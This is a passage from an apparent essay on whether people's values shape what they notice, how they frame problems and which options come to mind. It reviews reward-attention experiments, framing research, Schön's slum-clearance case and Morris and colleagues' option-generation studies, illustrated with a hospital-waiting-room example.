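Blum's passengers differ in sensitivity, but equally sensitive people can also notice different things. Suppose two new members of a hospital board, Ruth and Amir, spend a morning in the same waiting room. Ruth cares most about fairness, and Amir cares most about not wasting people's time. Ruth notices that patients who go up to the desk and ask are called sooner, and that an old man who speaks little English has been sitting there since nine. Amir notices that the receptionist is typing in details that patients have already written on a form, and that one of the consulting rooms is empty. Each could quickly confirm what the other noticed.

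When the board asks what is wrong with the clinic, Amir answers that waits are too long, and Ruth answers that quiet patients get passed over. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. If three patients arrive together and one doctor sees each of them for ten minutes, they wait 0, 10 and 20 minutes. Moving a quiet old man from last place to first would leave the average at 10 minutes. Amir will suggest dropping the duplicate typing and using the empty room, which would shorten everybody's wait, but the old man could still go last every time. Ruth will suggest numbered tickets or an interpreter, and the tickets would not change the average wait.

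This example assumes that Amir and Ruth noticed different things because their values differ. In real life, Amir might have spent ten years running a warehouse, and Ruth might have grown up interpreting for her parents in clinics like this one. To find out whether values direct attention, researchers have to separate the effects of values from those of past experience.

### What rewards do to attention

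The best-known experiments on value and attention use money. In *Value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) had 26 people search a display of coloured circles for a red or green one and report the direction of a line inside it. Correct answers usually earned five cents for one colour and one cent for the other. Red was the better-paid colour for half of the participants, and green was for the rest. After 1,008 trials the payments stopped, and the experimenters told participants to ignore colour and find the one odd shape among six. In half of the 480 new trials, one of the other shapes was red or green. These shapes slowed people down, and the better-paid colour slowed them more. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 24 new people, less training and doubled rewards, and 19 of them returned days later for another test.

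| Training | No rewarded colour present | Low-paying colour present | High-paying colour present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 trials | 665 ms | 673 ms | 681 ms |
| 240 trials | 667 ms | 675 ms | 682 ms |
| 240 trials, tested again 4 to 21 days later | 614 ms | 624 ms | 630 ms |

Ten other people did the long training for a flat fee, with no reward after each answer, and the colours did not slow them afterwards. The rewards therefore seem to have caused the effect, not practice at looking for red and green, though ten people is a small group. In a companion study of 18 people, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (2011), the same researchers made the coloured shape stand out among white ones. Responses took 655 milliseconds without a coloured shape, 710 with the low-paying colour and 728 with the high-paying one. Standing out mattered more than the size of the reward,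 and the 18-millisecond difference between the two colours faded over several hundred unpaid trials.

These experiments show that a few cents can redirect attention against a person's present purpose. They don't show that a concern for fairness works the same way, because none of the participants was committed to red.

De Cesarei, Mastria and Codispoti (2026), in *Distraction driven by reward history*, came closer to testing held values. Their 110 participants first looked at 90 pictures of plastic pollution in the sea. Then, in training, correct answers earned points towards a donation to a group fighting pollution, with the number of points depending on the colour of the letters. The rewarded colours later slowed people relative to the unrewarded colour, but only when the previous trial had contained the unrewarded one. An experiment with monetary rewards had the same result. Participants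 also filled in questionnaires about their environmental attitudes and behaviour. The researchers found no difference in distraction between people with low, medium and high scores, which counts against the idea that learned capture grows with how much people care about the reward. But the colours had nothing to do with pollution, so committed environmentalists may still notice pollution itself sooner than other people.

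Attention also affects which rewards people learn about. *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 153 people. One distracting colour signalled that a fast answer would earn ten times as many points, but participants were not told this. Every so often, half of them had to report the distractor's colour and the other half which side of the screen it had been on. The high-value colour slowed the first group by 10.4 milliseconds more than the low-value colour did. In the second group the difference was 1.2 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero. The first group learned to prioritise the valuable colour because their task made them attend to colour. Similarly, a person who never looks at how a queue works may not learn what they could gain by fixing it.

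Even a strong need does not always make relevant things easier to notice. *Does hunger promote the detection of foods?* tested this using inattentional blindness, in which people busy with a task fail to see something in plain view. Hunger had no measurable effect on whether participants noticed food. The researchers cautioned that the effect might have been too small for their method to detect, since it records only whether a person noticed the object.

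### Beliefs about equality

The most direct evidence about held values comes from Waldfogel, Sheehy-Skeffington and colleagues (2021), in *Ideology selectively shapes attention to inequality*. In five studies with 8,779 people, they compared what participants noticed with how desirable participants thought social equality was. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *How ideology selectively shapes attention to inequality*, people who valued equality more were more likely to mention inequality unprompted when they looked at pictures of everyday social scenes. They were also quicker to spot inequality-related changes in a picture.

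In another of the studies, Waldfogel and colleagues gave participants an incentive to detect unequal speaking time in a panel discussion. Egalitarians were more accurate than others when women got less time, but not when men did. Similarly, in a study of hiring, egalitarians pointed out an employer's bias against minorities more often than others did, but not an equivalent bias against the majority. The incentive in the speaking-time study makes it less likely that everyone noticed the same things and egalitarians merely reported more of them. However, an equal concern about every inequality would not produce this pattern. Egalitarians may care particularly about groups that are usually disadvantaged, or they may look for inequality affecting those groups first because they expect to find it there.

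People can also hold a value and fail to apply it. In *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, participants rated priorities from −7 to +7. A strong middle class averaged 4.1, almost as high as the 4.4 for making sure the poorest do as well as they can. Yet when participants judged the fairness of eight economic distributions, they gave too little weight to the middle groups, and their stated priorities did not explain why. Bond and colleagues similarly found that people overlook objectives in their own decisions.

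### Judging the same action in moral or practical terms

A person may notice an action without thinking of it as a moral matter. Someone holding an empty bottle may think only of the walk to the recycling bin, even though they care about the environment. In *The Importance of Moral Construal*, Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012) tested whether thinking of an action in moral terms changes how people evaluate it. They showed students 104 actions, such as recycling, shoplifting and studying, and analysed 44 students' answers. Each student rated a randomly chosen half of the actions by how morally right or wrong they would be, and the other half by how good or bad they would be for the student personally.

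The students took 3,595 milliseconds on average to make a moral rating, about 7 per cent less than the 3,877 they took to make a practical one. After each rating, they said how many other people should do the same thing, and they answered faster after a moral rating (1,254 milliseconds against 1,443). This first experiment labelled the moral scale "wrong" and "right" and the practical scale "bad" and "good", which might have affected the answers. In a second experiment with identical labels, moral ratings were still faster, at 3,188 milliseconds against 3,386. In a third, 145 people rated the same actions in both ways, switching between them every few seconds, and their moral ratings were again faster and also more extreme.

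The experimenters produced these differences by telling people which question to answer, and did not compare people with different values. They also did not measure which facts people noticed, and a faster answer could reflect simpler thinking about the same facts. The results still fit Van Bavel and colleagues' distinction between having a moral standard and applying it. A standard probably affects an evaluation only if the person thinks of the action in moral terms at that moment.

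Instructions can also change where people look. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, participants were asked to pick sometimes the item they liked more and sometimes the one they liked less. Their attention tended to follow the current task rather than always going to the item they liked more. This suggests that attention can change quickly when people's goals change, but an experimenter set these goals for only a few minutes, so they were not standing commitments.

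### From a situation to a stated problem

In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), John Dewey argued that inquiry starts from an unsettled situation, in which something is wrong but nobody knows what. The situation becomes a problem once somebody judges that it needs inquiry. His example is a fire alarm in a crowded hall, where people must first note what is already settled, such as the location of the aisles and exits, before they can think of ways out. Dewey held that how people conceive a problem determines which suggestions they consider and which data they select. Once Amir states the clinic's problem as long waits, he will collect waiting times and may never ask who gets called first.

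Dewey also denied that people can settle their aims before considering how to achieve them. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale about people who discovered roast pork when a house burned down with pigs inside, and who then burned down more houses whenever they wanted pork. They valued the pork without considering the houses they lost to get it. Anyone who considers that loss will start to want pork cooked in some other way.

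The title of Aurel Kolnai's *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) contradicts Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about means. Kolnai argued that serious deliberation involves weighing ends against each other as well as finding efficient ways to reach one of them. Wiggins added that ends are often too vague for people to start looking for means. Someone who wants an interesting holiday has to work out what would count as one before they can book anything. Ruth has the same problem, since fairness in a waiting room could mean taking people in order of arrival, taking them in order of medical need, or making sure that everyone can ask for help.

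Henry Richardson gave the most precise account of this step in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). Specifying a norm means adding relevant detail about who should do what, when, how or to whom, so that any action that satisfies the specified norm also satisfies the original one. Ruth might specify "treat patients fairly" as "see patients in order of arrival, unless someone's condition is urgent". She might then remember that patients who rely on the first bus always arrive after those who drive, and decide that her specification does not guarantee fair treatment. She would have learned more about what she values by trying to state the problem. Kim's account of small worlds begins once a person has a goal, and specification is one way to arrive at that goal.

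Richardson judges a specification by how well it fits with the person's other commitments after reflection. Critics can object that this leaves room for self-serving answers. A receptionist who admires assertive people could specify fairness as calling whoever asks first, and that might fit with everything else the receptionist believes. Requiring coherence rules out some excuses, because the receptionist would have to accept the same rule when waiting for a doctor, but it cannot guarantee that the commitments themselves are good.

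### One slum, two problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that social problems are unlike problems in chess or algebra because nobody can state them fully without some idea of the solution. They called such problems "wicked". Street crime, for example, might come from too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. They thought an analyst's world view influences the choice of explanation more than anything else does, but they did not test this.

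In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön called this part of professional work "problem setting", in which people name "the things to which we will attend" and frame the context in which they attend to them. Engineers have good techniques for building a road once they know which one to build, but those techniques don't cover the choice itself, which involves money, politics and geography all at once.

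Schön's best-known policy case, from his 1979 essay *Generative Metaphor*, is the clearing of American slums. In the early 1950s, officials in Washington, DC, planned to demolish and rebuild a poor district in the south-west of the city. Surveys had found that 64.3 per cent of the homes were beyond repair and 57.8 per cent had outside toilets. The owners of a department store went to court because their building was not a slum, but the Supreme Court sided with the planners in *Berman v. Parker* (1954). The planners believed that the whole area needed redesigning, or it might become a slum again, "as though possessed of a congenital disease". On this view, the problem was how to remove blight and stop it returning, which repairing houses one at a time could not do and sparing a sound shop could hinder.

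Other researchers looked at similar districts, notably the West End of Boston, and saw working communities. Residents had relatives, friends and familiar shops within a few streets, and many of them liked living there. If the problem is how to give these people better homes without breaking up their community, the obvious solutions are plumbing, repairs, and new houses on empty plots at prices the same families can afford. Under this framing, clearance would destroy what the policy ought to protect. After the city demolished the West End, the psychologist Marc Fried interviewed 250 women who had lived there and reported in *Grieving for a Lost Home* (1963) that 46 per cent had suffered severe or lasting grief, which an official who counted only sound dwellings would have missed.

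The outside toilets and the family ties were both real, so better information about either would not have settled how to state the problem. Values plausibly played a part, since planners who care about public health have good reason to pay attention to toilets. But Schön emphasised metaphor. Anyone who calls a district blighted or diseased is already close to proposing to cut the disease out, whatever they think of its residents.

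### The framing effect

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used "framing" in a narrower sense in their best-known experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent preferred the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of the second group preferred the certain option.

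If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the two certain options are the same, and so are the two gambles. Every programme saves 200 people on average. In Savage's terms, the two descriptions of each programme assign the same consequences to the same states, so they describe a single act. Someone who prefers the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other has a reason to reconsider once they see this. Critics reply that some readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. David Mandel (2014) found that the effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly", although Chick and colleagues (2016) still found it after clarifying the wording.

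The slum case is different because the two problem statements describe different facts and lead to different options. A planner who hears that a blighted district is also a close community has learned something new about it, and could consistently switch from clearance to repair. Switching disease programmes because "die" replaced "be saved" would usually be inconsistent.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the frame a decision maker adopts depends partly on the wording of the problem and partly on their own norms, habits and characteristics. But the disease experiment changed only the wording, and both groups presumably wanted to save as many lives as possible. It therefore gives no evidence that people with different values frame a situation differently.

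### Habit or commitment

A retired plumber notices a dripping pipe in a stranger's house whether or not it matters to him. Perhaps people mostly notice what their work, upbringing and past rewards have trained them to see. Much of the evidence fits this view. According to Garre-Frutos and colleagues, earlier experiments found that a once-rewarded stimulus can keep capturing attention after the reward has lost its worth, and in one case more than a year after training. The executives Simon and Dearborn studied tended to see problems in their own line of business. In *Educating the Reflective Practitioner* (1987), Schön observed that nutritionists treat child malnutrition as a matter of diet, agronomists as a matter of food production and economists as a matter of purchasing power or the distribution of wealth. They frame the problem differently even though they may all want equally badly for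 the children to be fed.

Defenders of commitment can answer that commitments often work through habit. Herman's rules of moral salience come from upbringing, and Aristotle thought that people become virtuous through practice. Ruth may notice the old man out of habit, but she may have formed the habit because she cares about fairness. This reply is reasonable, but it makes habit and commitment harder to tell apart as explanations. If Ruth stopped caring about fairness and went on noticing queue-jumpers for years, her present values would explain very little of what she notices, even though her past commitment would explain how the habit began.

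One way to separate commitment from habit would be to change what people care about without changing their training. Noticing that depends on commitment should then fade or shift, while habitual noticing should persist for a while, as the captured attention did in the reward experiments. Another way would be to measure students' values before they train as accountants or nurses, and to show them the same scenes before and after training. If students with different values already noticed different things before training, professional training could not be the reason, although their childhoods might be. If the differences appeared only during training and followed the profession rather than the values, habit would be the better explanation.

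Unfamiliar situations could also help distinguish the effects of values from those of practice, because a value is supposed to apply across situations, while a trained response should work best on familiar cues. Waldfogel and colleagues found that egalitarians were better at detecting unfairness towards women and minorities, but egalitarians may have spent years reading and arguing about those groups. Researchers could invent a society with two unfamiliar groups, tell participants which one is usually worse off, and see who notices when that group gets less speaking time. If egalitarians still noticed more often, practice with particular groups would be a less convincing explanation.

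## How options come to mind

Ruth and Amir could have suggested almost anything to the hospital board, including closing the clinic on Fridays, but each thought of only two changes. People who aren't given a list of options usually think of a few reasonable ones and never consider the rest. Psychologists call the options a person evaluates the consideration set, a term from research on shoppers in the 1960s.

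In *Why We Should Talk About Option Generation in Decision-Making Research* (2013), Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch treat an option as a mental representation of a possible course of action, rather than as an opportunity in the outside world. The consulting room stood empty all morning, but using it became an option for Amir only when he thought of it and believed it was feasible. Ruth never noticed the room, so she never had that option to reject. Most experiments on the subject use much simpler options than plans for a clinic, usually foods, brands or months of the year.

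### Two estimates of how good an option is

A cook who has enjoyed steak on many evenings has a stored impression that steak is good. This impression is a cached value, an average over past experience that ignores present circumstances. If tonight's guest is a vegetarian, the cook can also work out a context-specific value, which is that steak would be a bad choice tonight. This takes more effort because the cook has to think through what would happen. Neither estimate is a value in the sense that Ruth's commitment to fairness is.

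Researchers have usually treated the two estimates as rivals, with cached values driving habits and context-specific values driving plans. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, proposed instead that people use them at different stages. In their model, a person in context C takes four steps:

1. Look up the cached value V̂(A) of every possible action A.
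2. Call K actions to mind, with probabilities proportional to their cached values.
3. Work out the context-specific value V(A, C) of each of those K actions.
4. Choose one of the K actions, with probability proportional to V(A, C).

Suppose the cook knows four dishes, with cached values of 8 for steak, 6 for mushroom risotto, 4 for lentil soup and 2 for fish pie. If two dishes come to mind, steak will be one of them 72 per cent of the time and risotto 61 per cent. When a guest is vegetarian, the context-specific values are 8 for the risotto, 6 for the soup and 0 for the other two. A cook who thinks only of steak and soup will serve the soup, although the risotto would be better. The risotto doesn't come to mind 39 per cent of the time, and the cook can't choose it then, however carefully they evaluate the other dishes. But the cook might keep thinking. Morris and colleagues expect that people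 often evaluate a few options and then look for more if none is good enough, much as in Simon's satisficing.

Morris and colleagues simulated agents with 1,000 possible actions and a limited amount of time. Looking up cached values took no time, working out one context-specific value took 1 unit, and carrying out an action took 25. Each agent had 1,025 units, enough to evaluate every action and act once, or to act 41 times on cached value alone. For simplicity, the agents considered the K actions with the highest cached values, rather than a random draw, and picked the best of those. When the correlation between cached and context-specific values was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the best K ranged from 2 to 12. When the correlation was perfect, acting on cached value alone earned the most.

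With a correlation of 0.5, these assumptions imply roughly the following totals. Rewards are in standard deviations above the average action.

| How the agent decides | Reward per action | Number of actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest cached value | 1.62 | 41 | 66 |
| Evaluates the five with the highest cached values | 2.44 | 34 | 83 |
| Evaluates five at random | 1.16 | 34 | 40 |
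| Evaluates all 1,000 | 3.24 | 1 | 3 |

The advantage of considering only a small set of actions depends partly on how long thinking and acting take. Habit does better when acting takes barely longer than thinking and the two values agree closely. Evaluating every action does nearly as well when there are only 20 and each takes a long time to carry out. Morris and colleagues also left out decisions people make only once, such as where to go to university. Values may matter most in these decisions, where people have no record of how well each option has turned out.

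### Dinner after dental surgery

To test the model, Morris and colleagues used situations in which people's usual favourites would be poor choices. In their first experiment, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. Afterwards they listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the restrictions.

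The researchers analysed answers from 185 people. Of the foods that came to mind, 66 per cent scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13 per cent below it. For fit to the situation, the figures were 49 and 33 per cent. A food one standard deviation higher in liking was 0.47 standard deviations higher in its estimated chance of coming to mind, compared with 0.16 for fit. But when people chose among the foods that had come to mind, fit mattered far more than liking. Of the foods they chose, 85 per cent scored above the midpoint for fit and only 3 per cent below it.

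In a second experiment, 90 people planned dinner for a friend on crutches who had similar needs, knowing they would not eat any of it. General liking still predicted what came to mind (0.57, against 0.17 for fit). The friend's needs had a strong effect on which dish people chose but only a modest effect on which dishes they thought of. A third experiment, with 105 people, tested whether familiar foods come to mind simply because people eat them often. Liking had an effect of 0.34, compared with 0.12 for frequency and 0.10 for fit.

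A weakness of the food experiments is that nobody knows which foods a participant could have thought of but didn't. The researchers therefore had to estimate each food's chance of coming to mind, using assumptions about the foods people never mentioned. If people know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike, liked dishes would come up more often even if cached value had no effect.

### Twelve months and a few points

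Using the months of the year avoids this problem because there are exactly twelve. In the next three experiments, Morris and colleagues gave each month a random number of points from 1 to 12, and participants learned the points by choosing between pairs of months 132 times. Participants then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The best answer is May. The researchers stressed that the earlier points were irrelevant to this task. Afterward, participants reported which months had come to mind.

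Months with more points came to mind slightly more often. The researchers measured this as a change in log odds for each extra point. Because log odds are hard to picture, the last column of the table converts the effect into a probability. It shows how likely the month with the highest value would be to come to mind if the month with the lowest value had a 25 per cent chance.

| Experiment | People analysed | Change in log odds per point | Implied chance for the highest-value month |
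|---|---|---|---|
| First months task | 324 | 0.032 | 32% |
| Preregistered repeat | 373 | 0.021 | 30% |
| Repeat that also varied how often people chose each month | 326 | 0.031 | 32% |
| Later study, months that won points | 1,787 in both groups | 0.021 | 30% |
| Later study, months that lost points | | 0.004 | 26% |

These effects are small. A month worth twelve times as many points as another was perhaps five to seven percentage points more likely to come to mind. Among the months that came to mind, people chose based on the third letter, and the points had no detectable effect. The small effects may reflect the experiment rather than a flaw in the model, since a few points earned in one session are a weak substitute for preferences formed over years of dinners. The effects in the food experiments were larger, but those results depend on assumptions about the options people didn't mention.

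The straight-line calculation in the table doesn't show that, in pooled results, the very worst months came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones. Extreme values, as well as high ones, therefore seem to make a month more likely to come to mind. To separate the two effects, Morris and colleagues ran the later study with 1,787 people. Half learned months that won points, and half learned months that lost between 1 and 12 points. If only extremeness mattered, the months with the largest losses should have come to mind most in the second group. Neither those months nor the ones with the smallest losses did. The effect of value was clear for gains and absent for losses, although the difference between the groups was uncertain.

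Morris and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that good options and extreme options both come to mind more easily, and these two effects might have cancelled out when the extreme options were bad. The other is that perhaps only past gains bring options to mind. The second explanation matters because many values are about avoiding harm. If it is correct, a person who mainly wants to avoid hurting anyone may get little help from cached value in thinking of the least harmful option.

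### Asking for the worst

In another experiment, 387 people imagined that someone had offered to cook them dinner. Half named the meal they would most want, and half the meal they would least want. People looking for a disliked meal were over six times more likely to think of one they liked than people looking for a liked meal were to think of one they disliked. A similar study asked 395 people for the best or worst month from the training. Good months came to mind during the search for the worst more than bad months did during the search for the best. Morris and colleagues call that result preliminary because it combines two rounds of data collection, only one of which was statistically significant by itself.

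These results suggest that the pull towards good options is partly outside people's control. They count against the idea that people use value as an ordinary search term, the way a car buyer uses price. A buyer can search for cars over $20,000 as easily as for cars under $20,000, so people who searched their memories this way should be able to look for bad meals as easily as for good ones.

All of this evidence depends on what people say came to mind. Participants in the food and months studies made their lists after deciding, and may have forgotten options or added ones that occurred to them later. Asking people to list possibilities aloud while they decide may change the decision. In a study of gambles, *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, people's choices differed before and after they generated possible outcomes.

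Tracking eye movements can avoid both problems. Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026), in *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, had people make decisions while looking at a blank screen. Participants looked towards the places where they had originally seen relevant information, and where they looked predicted how their choices developed. A neural network that learned to weigh the effort of retrieving a memory against its expected benefit reproduced the pattern. This suggests that people can direct retrieval towards what will help with the present decision, which fits less easily with a model in which past averages mostly determine what comes to mind. However, participants were recalling relevant experiences, and people may come up with new courses of action differently.

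### Taking the first idea

Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, gave a simpler account, without the careful comparison at the end. They argued that in familiar but loosely defined situations, people do well to choose one of the first options that come to mind. They tested this on athletes in a realistic sports situation and found that strategies producing fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions. Their explanation is that each idea brings related ideas to mind, so later options become less like a good first one.

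*When to blink and when to think* reports a similar result from a study of 54 handball players. Those who preferred intuition chose better attacking moves, and chose them faster, than those who preferred deliberation. The experts were more intuitive than the other players, so skill may explain part of the difference, and a beginner who takes the first idea may not do as well.

If people take the first option they think of, their choice depends almost entirely on what brings that option to mind. An experienced nurse who always thinks first of the quickest way to clear a queue may never consider a fairer one, even if she would prefer it on reflection.

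### What memory supplies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, studied how memory, rather than past reward, affects choice. They asked 2,811 people to choose an item from one of six categories, such as fruit, fast-food chains or running shoes. Some chose from a printed menu, while others typed an answer without one. McDonald's, apples and salmon were among the items chosen more often without a menu. A separate group of 256 people listed as many members of each category as they could in a minute or less. The items chosen more often without a menu were generally ones that people recalled easily.

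The researchers then combined recall and preference in one formula. The probability of choosing item i without a menu is

P(i) ∝ Σₘ P(m) · P(i | m)

Here m is a set of items that might come to mind, P(m) is the probability that exactly those items come to mind, and P(i | m) is the probability of choosing i from them. Suppose there are only two restaurants. People remember the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, independently, and when they think of both, 60 per cent choose the second. Both come to mind 27 per cent of the time, only the first 63 per cent and only the second 3 per cent. Among people who think of at least one, about 79 per cent choose the first restaurant, although most would choose the second from a list of both.

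Zhang and colleagues estimated recall from the listing task and preference from the menu choices, then predicted the choices of people who had no menu. Averaged over the six categories, the formula explained 94 per cent of the variation in how often people chose each item. Preference alone explained 69 per cent, recall alone 53 per cent, and a version of "take the first" 22 per cent, though the accuracy of "take the first" varied widely between categories. They accept that "take the first" may work better when people are short of time or the situation rules out bad options. Their shoppers, unlike a handball player in an attack, had no time limit.

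Adidas shows why the formula multiplies recall and preference instead of adding them. People recalled Adidas almost as often as Nike, but only Nike gained much when people chose without a menu, because few people forgot Nike and those who thought of both brands usually chose Nike. In brain scans of 28 people, choosing without a menu involved regions associated with valuing things and regions associated with searching memory. A patient with dementia might therefore choose sensibly from a list in a clinic but struggle at home, where nobody supplies the options.

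This is the most accurate of the models, but it predicts a whole group's choices from other groups' averages, so it cannot show whether a person's tastes affect what that person remembers. Ease of recall and preference were also correlated, at between 0.42 and 0.84 depending on the category. People may recall some brands easily partly because they like them, as Morris and colleagues would expect, or like them partly because they come across them so often.

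Economists have begun to model how preferences could affect which options come to mind. In Li, Tang and Zhang's *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), a person notices some options by chance, and these remind them of others. News about the Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car, might remind a buyer of the similar-looking Porsche Taycan. In one extension, preferences influence how this chain continues, so two people with different preferences can end up considering different options even if they have the same associations and start with the same options. The model shows that this is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

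### Lions and warthogs

Mills and Phillips (2022) argue in *What comes to mind?* that value is only one of many features that bring things to mind. In their example, people asked to think of crimes probably think of murder before jaywalking, although they don't remember murder as the better option. On this account, people represent the members of a category by features such as size, danger or cost, and tend to think of members that score high or low on the features that matter most for that category. For example, value usually matters for dinners, and danger matters for zoo animals.

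They tested this in seven familiar categories. One group of people listed ten members of each category. A second group described similarities and differences between pairs of members, such as a panther and an owl, and the researchers collected these as features. A third group rated how well each feature described each member. From these ratings, the researchers worked out which features predicted what came to mind. Zoo animals were more likely to come to mind if they were striking and less likely if they were quiet.

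To find out which features people naturally use, Mills and Phillips then gave 300 more people 30 seconds at a time to list category members with a particular feature. Most people can list large animals quickly, but animals with large feet for their body size take longer. The easier a feature made listing, the better it tended to predict what came to mind, with a correlation of 0.61 across all seven categories. The correlation ranged from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants. Jobs are the category closest to a serious life decision, so the weak correlation there is a reason for caution in applying the finding to such decisions.

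The fuller version of this work, Mills and Phillips's *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces* (2023), added a decision. According to Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023), participants imagined taking children who feared large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. Large, striking and dangerous animals still came to mind first, but participants then chose something cute.

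In both the zoo test and the dental-surgery dinner, people thought of unsuitable options and then picked a suitable one. Mills and Phillips attribute the unsuitable options to the features people use to think about zoo animals, whereas Morris and colleagues would attribute them to how rewarding each animal had been on past visits. The test separates these explanations only if the dangerous animals are not also people's favourites, because somebody who has always enjoyed the lions most would think of lions on either account. The crime example separates them better, but people can think of a crime without considering whether to commit it.

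Mills and Phillips suggest that a feature becomes important when it has often been useful to know about. Cached value could be one such feature, and a very useful one for choosing meals. Under their account, a person's values could also have more influence on which options come to mind. Someone who cares about the climate might get used to thinking about the emissions from different foods, so low-emission meals might come to mind easily even if they aren't favourites. Mills and Phillips proposed testing whether differences between people in which features matter predict differences in what comes to mind, but their experiments averaged results across people.

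### Problems without a category

Foods and zoo animals belong to categories that people already know. Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022), in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, used messier situations. In one, a participant's partner needs a medicine that they cannot afford. In another, a friend's arm gets trapped during a hike with no phone signal. Across three studies, 477 people each read eight or ten situations and listed six or eight things they could do in each.

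The researchers compared the answers using a language model that represents each sentence as a point in a 384-dimensional space, with similar meanings close together. People's first options were relatively alike, and later ones differed more from person to person. Participants also rated later options lower. In the study that asked how good each option was, the correlation between an option's place in the list and its average rating was −0.99. This correlation is based on only six averages and shows that ratings fell steadily, but it doesn't measure how much they fell. The instructions may have contributed to the decline, because people who have to give six answers must go on after they would normally have stopped.

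Less predictably, each person's own later options became more alike across unrelated problems, even though different people's later options grew apart. One participant, whose first idea for the trapped friend was to "cut her arm off", later suggested doing nothing, both for her and for a quite different problem. Srinivasan and colleagues think that tired participants may fall back on all-purpose answers. These answers could also reflect lasting habits of thought, but nobody has tested whether they follow a person's values.

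In the third study, participants rated how rational, moral, normal and probable their options were, and the options that came to mind first tended to be rated higher on all four. This is compatible with moral values influencing the order, and people may fail to think of some immoral options at all. But common, sensible actions are often moral too, so someone who first thinks of asking relatives for money may do so because it is moral or just because it is what people usually do.

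### How people differ

The closest evidence that people with different values think of different options concerns attitudes to risk. In *Risk preferences in option generation*, participants thought of actions for loosely defined situations and rated how risky each one was. People more inclined to take risks generated more risky options. Participants' mood was also related to how risky their options were. The study links a lasting disposition to the options people generate, but taking risks is not the same as valuing risk, since a reckless driver may wish to be more careful. People who often take risks will also have more experience of risky actions to draw on, so either disposition or memory could explain the result.

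Openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, might also lead people to think of more varied options. Srinivasan and colleagues measured it in two of their studies but left out the results for lack of space. In two of the three studies, people whose options varied more tended to produce options with a less positive tone, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers used participants' own ratings of the options.

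*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Option Generation in Everyday Life Decision-Making* (2018) reports that, among 157 people, the same mental abilities supported option generation across different everyday situations. Some people may therefore list more options because they have better memories, rather than because they care more. Any comparison between people with different values would have to account for differences in ability.

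People seem to believe that someone's values affect which options come to that person's mind. *Inverse option generation* gives the example of a friend who is planning dinner for a vegetarian couple and considers pizza, burritos and penne alfredo before settling on a stir-fry. Pizza and burritos are common enough to occur to anyone, but penne alfredo is less common, so a listener may conclude that the friend particularly loves it. In four studies, participants drew similar inferences from uncommon options.

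Such inferences can be reasonable. In an invented example, one person in ten loves penne alfredo, and it comes to mind for 20 per cent of those who love it and 2 per cent of everyone else. Then 2 per cent of all people love it and think of it, while 1.8 per cent think of it without loving it, so someone who mentions it has a 53 per cent chance of loving it. If one person in ten loves pizza, and it comes to mind for 70 per cent of those who love it and 50 per cent of everyone else, mentioning pizza raises the chance of loving it only from 10 to 13 per cent.

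A related study, *Who Likes It More?*, found that people think someone with a small consideration set likes the options in it more, but the category as a whole less, than someone with a large set does. Someone considering two wines, for example, seems to like those wines more than someone considering twelve likes theirs, but to like wine in general less. Both studies are evidence about how people interpret each other's options, not about whether those interpretations are correct. The friend may have thought of penne alfredo only because it was on the menu at lunch.

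### Liking something and valuing it

Most of the evidence for cached value comes from food preferences and points. A food preference such as liking steak is not a value in Keeney's sense. It concerns a single food, need not come from reflection, and may be one the person regrets.

Suppose someone who has loved steak for thirty years becomes a vegetarian for the animals' sake. Her cached value is 7 for steak and 4 for lentil curry, but each curry she now eats is worth 8 to her. In a common model of learning, each experience moves the cached value a tenth of the way towards the latest result, so the curry's cached value passes 7 after 14 curries. Steak stays at 7 because she never eats it again, so nothing lowers its value. She may go on thinking of steak for years, though she rejects it every time. In this example, her commitment changes what she chooses at once, but it changes which meals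 come to mind only gradually, as she cooks and enjoys new ones.

That may be too pessimistic, because some computer models of learning also update cached values by replaying or imagining outcomes. Someone might therefore come to value steak less by reflecting on how cattle live and die, without eating it again. People can also search memory for a suitable feature. Morris and colleagues suggest that this explains why fit had some effect in the dental-surgery experiment, since people can look for soft or dry foods. Ruth might likewise search for procedures that treat people equally, and people who write down their objectives before looking for options do something similar. But this kind of search works only when people have already labeled their memories with the feature. Few people can search for months by their third letter, and someone who has never thought about queues in terms of fairness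 may find "fair" nearly as hard to search for.

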